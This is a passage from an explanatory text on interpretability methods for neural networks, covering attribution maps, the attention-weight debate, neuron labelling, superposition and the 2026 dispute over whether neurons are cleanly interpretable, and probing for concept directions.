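These methods no longer agree when applied to transformers. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that gradient times input scores do not add up to a transformer's output, and traced the problem to attention heads and layer normalisation. An attention head multiplies its attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. For a product a*b, gradient times input gives a*b to each factor, so the total is twice the output. In layer normalisation the scores add up to zero, because scaling the input vector slightly does not change the result. The paper proposes treating the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass.

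*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance back through the attention weights. When two quantities that depend on the input are multiplied, its rule gives half the relevance to each. The calculation takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, and report more faithful scores than other methods gave.

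But the equal split is a convention, and it makes the scores depend on the order of operations. In the product a*b*c, the factor c gets half the relevance if the network multiplies a by b first, but only a quarter if it multiplies b by c first.

Several papers have since tried to improve or extend LRP for transformers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP should also attribute relevance to the positions of tokens. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that software already records for computing gradients, so that one program can handle different architectures. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about the gap between LRP scores and the effect of removing a token. In the toy network, the LRP scores are (3, 3) and the effects of removal are (4, 3).

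Other researchers already use the scores. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes them with AttnLRP's rules while a model runs, to reduce false statements in its output. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses attribution to study why language models fail on realistic benchmarks.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights look like a ready-made attribution, since every token already has a weight. Many papers on language processing displayed these weights as heatmaps over a text.

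Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights can be used to explain a network's predictions. Most of their networks read a text with an LSTM, an older type of network that passes information from word to word, then combined the results with a single attention layer. The tasks included judging film reviews, diagnosing patients from hospital notes and answering questions.

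"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. With an LSTM encoder, the average agreement between attention weights and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the task. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it was between 0.48 and 0.84.

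Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights in the trained network. Shuffling them often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and often found very different ones. In one negative film review, the network had attended mainly to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" produced essentially the same output. Jain and Wallace conclude that a heatmap highlighting "waste" would be misleading. The main exception was the diabetes task, where shifting attention away from a few telling words in a diabetic patient's notes changed the diagnosis score.

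Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients convincing but reject their argument from altered attention weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters learned along with the rest of the network, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the altered weights. They had also searched for altered weights separately for each text, which allows far more freedom than using one set of parameters for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

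They ran four experiments on LSTM classifiers. One forced all attention weights to be equal. This lowered the F1 score, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They dropped the news tasks because attention weights cannot explain much if the network barely needs attention. Another experiment trained the same network from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary when nobody deliberately alters them. They varied little on short film reviews but a lot on patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights for those patients less surprising.

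They also gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On longer film reviews, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal weights. The LSTM's attention weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task, but this doesn't show that those words determined the LSTM's own output for a particular review.

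In the last experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's outputs while attending to different words. For the longer film reviews, its F1 score was 0.906, as good as the original's, despite substantially different attention. The differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and attention weights from a more extreme version guided the simpler network poorly, giving an F1 score of 0.700. Wiegreffe and Pinter still advise caution about treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. But the second network has different parameters, so its attention is only weak evidence about the first network unless networks with the same outputs arrive at them in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg questioned.

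Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided this difficulty by altering attention weights within a trained classifier and measuring the effects. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but the relationship was noisy, and rankings that used gradients often predicted the effects better. One reason is that a weight's effect depends on the vector it multiplies, so a weight of 0.9 on a vector of zeros contributes nothing. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions corrections for the size of these vectors and changes to training intended to make attention more faithful.

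People still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a legal case, defends the weights as a partial explanation. It checks them by removing the sentences with the most attention and seeing whether the predictions change. This is a reasonable way to use attention, since removing the sentences provides evidence beyond the weights themselves.

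There is even less reason to read attention weights as importance scores in transformers. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention and gradients disagreed because the LSTM had already mixed information from different words before the attention layer. The two agreed more when the model used the simple encoder, which supports this explanation. A transformer mixes information again in every layer, so a head in layer 20 that attends to the position of "waste" may be collecting information from other words. Its attention weights therefore do not measure how much a word in the input affected the output.

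### Maps from randomised networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, however much of the network was random. The maps that did not change looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

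The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, the maps for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird. The maps also stayed similar to the originals when they ranked the pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. When they included the sign, the correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from the baseline, so the shape of a bright object on a dark background remains visible even if the gradient is meaningless.

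A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the digit's shape was recognisable in the maps from integrated gradients. A person who saw only those maps could have mistaken them for explanations of a working classifier.

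*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how strongly these tests count against the methods. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), the 2021 paper objects that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test that used pictures combining several objects or parts of objects.

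This is a fair objection to rejecting guided backpropagation based on these images alone. But Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input under certain conditions, and testing on new images does not address that finding. Passing the test is not strong evidence for a method either, since even a map of pure noise would pass if the noise depended on the weights.

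### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that when integrated gradients, SHAP or a similar method gives a variable a positive score, the score can be no better than a guess for predicting whether raising the variable would raise the output. The theorem applies to every method that is complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, then each variable's score depends only on its own function.

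A case with one variable shows the problem. Suppose one model computes x/2, and another computes 2x up to x = 1 and 3 - x after that. Both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so with a baseline of 0, every complete method must give x a score of 1 in both models. But increasing x slightly from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the small range of changes that the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. Now take any rule that uses only the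 scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has. Its guaranteed success rates on the two behaviours satisfy

```
specificity + sensitivity <= 1
```

and a coin flip already achieves 1. The plain gradient escapes this result for sufficiently small changes, since it does not depend on what the model does at a distant baseline.

The theorem is about the worst case, so these methods may work better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 inputs per dataset, they varied one variable at a time and recorded whether raising or lowering it increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Predictions of these results from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes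 did much better on tables, but no method was much better than guessing on images. The image results may understate how well the methods work in everyday use, because they concern single pixels, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap.

Integrated gradients divides the difference between two outputs exactly among the input features. It was never meant to predict the effect of small changes, so its scores can't show whether changing a feature would affect the output, though people often use them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that made a similar inference from Shapley values, taking values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

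*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) addresses the problem by scoring groups of variables instead of separate variables. It proves that scores for separate variables fail even on very simple functions if the variables are correlated, and that scores for groups can succeed.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it, which can take many runs. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing any of ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Guaranteeing a 90% chance of detecting such an effect takes about 20,000 runs, even for a model whose output cannot change faster than its input.

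### What an attribution map justifies

An attribution map supports a claim about a prediction only if we know what its scores measure. A radiologist can conclude from a gradient map that making a certain pixel slightly brighter would raise the score for pneumonia. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline support claims about how the score differs from the score for that image, which may be of little interest to someone comparing the patient with a healthy person. An image of a healthy chest might be a better baseline, and using it could change the map completely.

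Neither map is enough to support the claim that the network "looked at" the left lung and would have answered differently without it. Supporting that claim requires altering the left lung in the image and running the network again, preferably with more than one kind of replacement. A map is useful for choosing which regions to alter, because it takes much less computation than trying them all. In the toy network, anyone can run the input (0, 1) to check that the output would be 2 if x1 were zero, whereas the claim that x1 contributed 3 to the output depends on the choice of method and baseline.

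## What does a single neuron respond to?

To explain a network by one of its neurons, researchers need a *label*, a short description of what makes that neuron active on any input, whereas an attribution map scores the pixels or words of a single input. Researchers usually start by running a large collection of images or texts through the network, recording the neuron's activation on each, and looking for what the inputs with the highest activations have in common.

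Photographs contain many things at once, so the ones that activate a neuron most strongly usually fit more than one label. In their article on feature visualisation, Olah and colleagues show a neuron in the image network GoogLeNet for which these photographs include pictures of baseballs. The neuron might respond to baseballs, or just to the stripes that the stitching makes.

### Images made to excite a neuron

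*Activation maximisation* narrows the choice by constructing an image that excites the neuron as strongly as possible. The search starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the neuron's activation a with respect to every pixel, and changes the image x slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats this step hundreds of times:

```
x_new = x + step * gradient of ( a(x) - penalty(x) )
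```

In the toy network, the neuron h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2) has a gradient of (1, -1) whenever it is active. If both input variables must stay between 0 and 3, the search raises x1 and lowers x2 until it reaches (3, 0), the input that activates h2 most. A search that starts at (1, 3) never moves, because the neuron is inactive there and its gradient is zero. Some software therefore lets a gradient through inactive neurons at the start of the search.

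Without the penalty, the search tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but has no recognizable content. Olah and colleagues discouraged such noise and shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that survive small movements could build up. For the baseball neuron, this produced stripes. These restrictions make the images readable, but the researcher's choices then partly determine what appears. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a critical essay, adds that the images are often abstract and strange-looking unless someone has picked out the clear ones.

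### Scoring a label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well a label fits instead of judging it by eye. They used a dataset in which people had marked more than a thousand concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each channel k, they found the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the region M_k of each image where it does so. If L_c is the region that shows concept c, the overlap score is

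```
               sum over images of |M_k ∩ L_c|
IoU(k, c)  =  --------------------------------
               sum over images of |M_k ∪ L_c|
```

which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. The channel's label is the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

That threshold is low. Suppose a channel's marked regions cover 100 pixels, dogs cover 1,000, and the two overlap on 50. The score is 50/1,050, or 0.048, so the channel counts as a dog detector even though half of its strongest responses fall outside dogs and it misses 95% of the dog pixels. The method also can't find concepts missing from the dataset.

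Bau and colleagues used the same score to test whether it makes sense to label single channels. They randomly rotated the space of activations in one layer of the network AlexNet. The rotation loses no information, but it replaces every channel with a mixture of the original channels. The number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by about 80%. Training had evidently aligned concepts with individual channels far more often than chance would.

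Language models have too many neurons for people to label, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 wrote each label after reading excerpts that strongly activated the neuron, with the activation shown for each token. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only the label and new excerpts, and predicted the activation for each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 if the label is useless.

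A label can score well and still be too broad. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on "Avengers" and 0 on "the", "film" and "actor". Given the label "cinema", GPT-4 might predict 10 for "Avengers", 5 each for "film" and "actor", and 0 for "the". The correlation between the predicted and actual activations would be 0.82.

Most of the real labels did much worse than that. Only 1.7% of the neurons had a label that scored above 0.7, which means the label accounted for about half of the variation in the neuron's activation. The test mixed random excerpts with ones that strongly activate the neuron. Labels written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4's limitations as a labeller don't fully explain the low scores.

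### Labels that look right

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. A neuron's top sentences within one collection of text often shared an obvious pattern, but its top sentences in another collection shared a different one. Looking at only one collection can therefore mislead researchers about what a neuron responds to.

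The toy neuron h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) shows how this can happen. In data where x2 is always close to zero, the strongest examples all have a high x1, so "responds to x1" looks like an excellent label, but "responds to x2" looks just as good in data where x1 hardly varies. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the problem partly to common text collections covering only narrow slices of possible English. Researchers can guard against this by using several collections and by looking at moderate activations as well as the highest ones.

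Optimised images can be completely misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that activation maximisation produced a planted picture unrelated to what the neuron normally responds to, while the networks treated ordinary photographs almost as before. They added neurons that distinguish photographs from optimised images. The target neuron responds normally to inputs that look like photographs, but for any other input it responds to the planted picture. Because the search starts from noise, it ends at the planted picture.

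This result requires tampering with the network, so it matters most to an auditor who doesn't trust the developer. But Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered network and found that optimised images activate many of its layers quite differently from photographs of the same class. An optimised image may therefore show little about how a neuron behaves on the inputs people care about.

### The curve detectors

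The best-supported labels are probably those of the curve detectors, a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Each responds to a curved line at a particular orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) devoted a whole article, *Curve Detectors*, to establishing this.

Optimised images for these neurons show curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. To look beyond the strongest activations, Cammarata sorted over 800 images that excited one of the neurons to different degrees. Images that excited it more strongly contained the expected curve more often, while many that excited it weakly did not contain one. The researchers also drew artificial curves of varying orientation and radius, which rules out the possibility that the neuron responds to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs. When they rotated an image, one neuron's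 activation fell and that of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

They then examined the neurons' weights. A curve detector has positive weights for earlier neurons that detect lines and smaller curves along its preferred curve, and negative weights for those that detect the opposite orientation. In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set weights by hand according to this account, and the resulting artificial neurons responded to curves much as the trained ones do. This is much stronger evidence than ten matching photographs, because a wrong account would probably have produced neurons that do something else.

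However, curves are easier to study than most features, because a researcher can draw one at any angle, which is not possible for a concept like sarcasm, and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels. These neurons' weak activations are also less well explained than their strong ones.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons deeper in InceptionV1 were harder to label. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several things that seem unrelated.

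The best-known explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each concept had its own neuron, and that it would be useful to represent many more.

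Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

```
d1 = ( 1.0,  0.00)
d2 = (-0.5,  0.87)
d3 = (-0.5, -0.87)

h         = f1*d1 + f2*d2 + f3*d3
readout_i = ReLU( d_i · h )
```

Here f1, f2 and f3 are the strengths of the three features, h is the vector of the two neurons' activations, and the dot is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and that of any two different directions is -0.5.

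| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the other two readouts would be -0.5, but ReLU sets them to zero, so the network reads the feature perfectly. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each reduces the other's readout from 1 to 0.5. When all three are active, their directions cancel and every readout is zero.

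Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If three features are each active 1% of the time, independently of one another, then when at least one is active, there is about a 1% chance that another is too. If each is active half the time, that chance rises to 57%.

These neurons are confusing when examined one at a time. The second neuron's activation rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3, and the two features may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together.

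Adding more features makes the readouts less exact. Five evenly spaced directions in two dimensions are 72 degrees apart, so a single active feature also adds 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour. The network can subtract a constant to remove this false signal, but that makes the active feature's readout too low. Astral Codex Ten gives a five-concept example in which "dog" and "heart" together could be mistaken for "apple".

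Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce such arrangements. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features and then restore it. When features were often active, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks packed in more of them, and in one case arranged five in a pentagon. This shows that superposition can arise, but not that it explains the cat-and-car neuron.

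If superposition is common, a list of labelled neurons is a poor description of a network. Much of the field therefore turned from neurons to learned sets of directions, mostly found with sparse autoencoders.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that this turn rested on a mistake. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Its main claim is that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that most neurons in modern language models are readable too.

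He now describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases matter because almost any two things have something in common if one looks long enough. A pool table has corners, so "V shapes" gives a reason to expect the neuron to respond to it, while "cats and cars" does not. A score on images that nobody had chosen in advance would be stronger evidence. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share.

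Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron extends from its first meaning to related ones, and from those to others. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

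Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions. If superposition is right, the things that share a neuron are largely arbitrary, and a smaller network should combine more of them in each neuron. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than unrelated things. He also attributes much of the confusion to the original design. With later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, he finds 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had once found almost none that were.

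A neuron in a language model can look arbitrary because the person examining it lacks information. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words. In another case, a tool that used only earlier text missed that a "Titanic" neuron was often active just before the word "boat".

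Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, the network as a whole would still have superposition. The 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL all write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap.

### What the percentages count

According to the essay, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

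A *pole* is the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Neurons in older networks have little or no negative side, because ReLU and similar functions cut it off. In many current language models, including Qwen3-32B, a neuron instead multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs:

```
activation = SiLU(gate) * up
```

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If the gate is 4 and up is 2, the activation is about 8. If up is -2, the activation is about -8, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. The positive and negative sides, or poles, can respond to different things. A neuron with one job on each side therefore has two jobs but counts as two poles with one job each.

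News coverage often set the 90% beside the 1.7% that Bills and colleagues reported in 2023. The figures differ in nearly every respect:

| Figure | Model | What was counted | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A label predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | 500 randomly chosen neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

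The 70% that Hindustan Times reports comes from the same model as the 1.7%, and with 500 neurons its sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. But the criterion is different. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test, because a short label may not predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token. Cammarata also used newer AI tools to find the meanings. Better tools, a more lenient criterion or both could account for the rise, and the two percentages aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

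The results also depend on how much of the activation range one examines. Cammarata notes that a "Trump" neuron also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Whether this counts as one meaning or several depends partly on definition, and he warns against treating any single score as precise. Similarly, thezvi, who thinks the work is important, says that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

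### The objections

Some readers called the essay a major moment in scientific history, but interpretability researchers were often less impressed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

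This objection weakens the 90% figure, because the "one main job" category allows offshoots and Cammarata himself says the figure depends on the threshold. It does less to weaken the claim that the groupings are not arbitrary. Related meanings are easier to study than random ones, whether they count as one meaning or three.

Nanda also worries that a researcher may correctly identify part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that nothing is missing. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might together form part of a plan to take over the world, which no label for either neuron alone would reveal.

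Two researchers are more critical of the essay, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, since someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledges that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

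Potts's description was fair to the language-model figures in October, when the essay called its audits preliminary and promised a technical paper. Goodfire published that paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) claim that neurons in MLP layers are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They test descriptions in several ways, including the kind of simulation Bills and colleagues used and writing new inputs to fit a description. They also compare neurons with random directions, much as Bau and colleagues did with their rotation. That comparison is essential because a capable AI labeller might find a plausible description for almost any direction. One neuron they examine responds mainly to "Colorado" but in rare cases to "Tornado". Cammarata is a co-author and Goodfire published the paper itself, so it is not an independent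 check.

Other groups have reached related conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which first appeared months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the directions that sparse autoencoders find. Explanations in terms of neurons therefore need not involve more parts than explanations in terms of those directions, but this doesn't establish that each neuron has a clear meaning.

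Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic Fellows project, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two different contexts: when it is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and when it is active for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description based on what activates it doesn't mention the name.

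Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against arbitrary mixing within a single output, though the count would miss a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

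## How are concepts found as directions in a network's activations?

Researchers can start with a concept, such as whether a statement is true, and look for it in the network, instead of starting with a neuron and looking for a concept that fits. They run labelled examples of true and false statements through the network, record the activations at one layer, and look for a direction that separates the two groups, which can exist even if the concept has no neuron of its own.

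### Probes and differences of means

A *linear probe* gives each activation vector h a score, w·h + b. Training adjusts the vector w and the constant b until the score is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. A *difference-of-means vector* is the average activation for the true statements minus the average for the false ones, and it requires no training.

These two methods can give different directions. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and four statements produce these activations:

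| Statement | Activation h | Score with difference of means, d = (2, 0, 0) | Score with probe, w = (1, -1, 0), b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, true | (3, 2, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| B, true | (5, 4, 1) | 10 | 1 |
| C, false | (1, 2, 1) | 2 | -1 |
| D, false | (3, 4, 1) | 6 | -1 |

The averages are (4, 3, 1) for the true statements and (2, 3, 1) for the false ones, so d is (2, 0, 0). This direction gives A and D the same score, so no cut-off sorts all four statements correctly. The first neuron's activation rises with truth, but it also rises with the second neuron's activation, which is unrelated to truth. The probe corrects for this by subtracting the second activation from the first.

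The difference of means is better for changing an activation. Adding d to C gives (3, 2, 1), which is exactly A's activation. Adding w to C gives (2, 1, 1), which the probe classifies as true, but this also lowers the second neuron's activation, even though that neuron averages 3 in both groups.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview of the company's research, gives the example of a difference-of-means vector for truthfulness, computed from true statements and otherwise similar false ones. The similarity matters because any other difference between the two groups, such as the length of the statements, becomes part of the vector.

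### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used probes to test whether a concept affects an image network's classifications. They called their method "testing with concept activation vectors" (TCAV). To find a vector for stripes, they collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by the network's activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points towards the striped examples and has a length of 1. In the example above, v would be w divided by its length, or (0.71, -0.71, 0).

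The next step is to calculate how fast the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", changes as the activations for an image x move slightly in this direction:

```
S(x) = (gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations) · v

TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)
```

If the gradient for one photograph is (2, 1, 5), S is 0.71, and moving towards the concept raises the zebra score. If the gradient for another is (1, 3, 5), S is -1.41. A TCAV score of 0.8 means that S is positive for 80% of the zebra photographs. The TCAV score uses only the sign of S, so a photograph whose zebra score barely responds counts as much as one whose zebra score responds strongly.

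Even a random set of images produces a vector, but a meaningless vector should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and reject a concept unless its average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. This test removed "dotted" as an explanation for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet. But passing the test doesn't show that a concept matters much. If the scores varied by about 0.1 from run to run, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs would be statistically significant.

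Using TCAV, Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for "zebra", red mattered for "fire engine", and the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron". To test the method against a known answer, they trained four networks on pictures captioned with a class name written on the image, varying the share of wrong names between networks. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people saw saliency maps for two of the networks, they could tell whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

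The method still has the probe's weaknesses. Suppose a class score in the three-neuron example is minus the second activation. Its gradient is (0, -1, 0), so S is 0.71 for every input and the TCAV score for truth is 1. Yet true and false statements have the same average class score. Retraining against other random examples won't reveal the problem if the first two neurons always vary together. Using d instead of w would give the correct sensitivity of zero here.

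### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* makes this a general claim about networks. Its weak form is that networks represent many concepts as directions, and the evidence for this is good. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites linear representations of places and dates in language models, and a "truth direction" that separates true from false statements on varied topics.

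*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

Finding many concepts with linear probes is only weak evidence that a network represents all its concepts as directions, because a linear probe would miss a concept that the network represents in some other way.

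The word "linear" also covers several claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which activations are sums of feature directions scaled by each feature's strength, from linear accessibility, in which a linear readout can recover each strength. Features in superposition can be linearly represented but only approximately accessible. The paper proves that even if both properties hold, the number of features a network can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

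Another definition is based on interventions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates Park and colleagues' condition that adding a concept's vector to the activations must make the concept more probable. A probe can detect a concept even when this condition doesn't hold.

### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known counterexample to the strong form is the days of the week. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange them in order around a circle. If Monday is day 0, the idealised position of day k is

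```
( cos(360° * k/7), sin(360° * k/7) )
```

which is (1, 0) for Monday and (-0.90, 0.43) for Thursday. A single direction would put the days in a row, with Sunday at the opposite end from Monday.

A representation that takes two numbers can still fit the strong form, because the numbers could be two separate features, like latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues therefore ask whether some rotation splits the representation into parts that vary independently, or parts that are never active together. No rotation does this for a circle, since one coordinate always limits the values the other can take. The circle still lies in a flat plane, and a linear probe with two outputs can read it. The circle contradicts the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not the claim that activations are sums of features.

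The researchers also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

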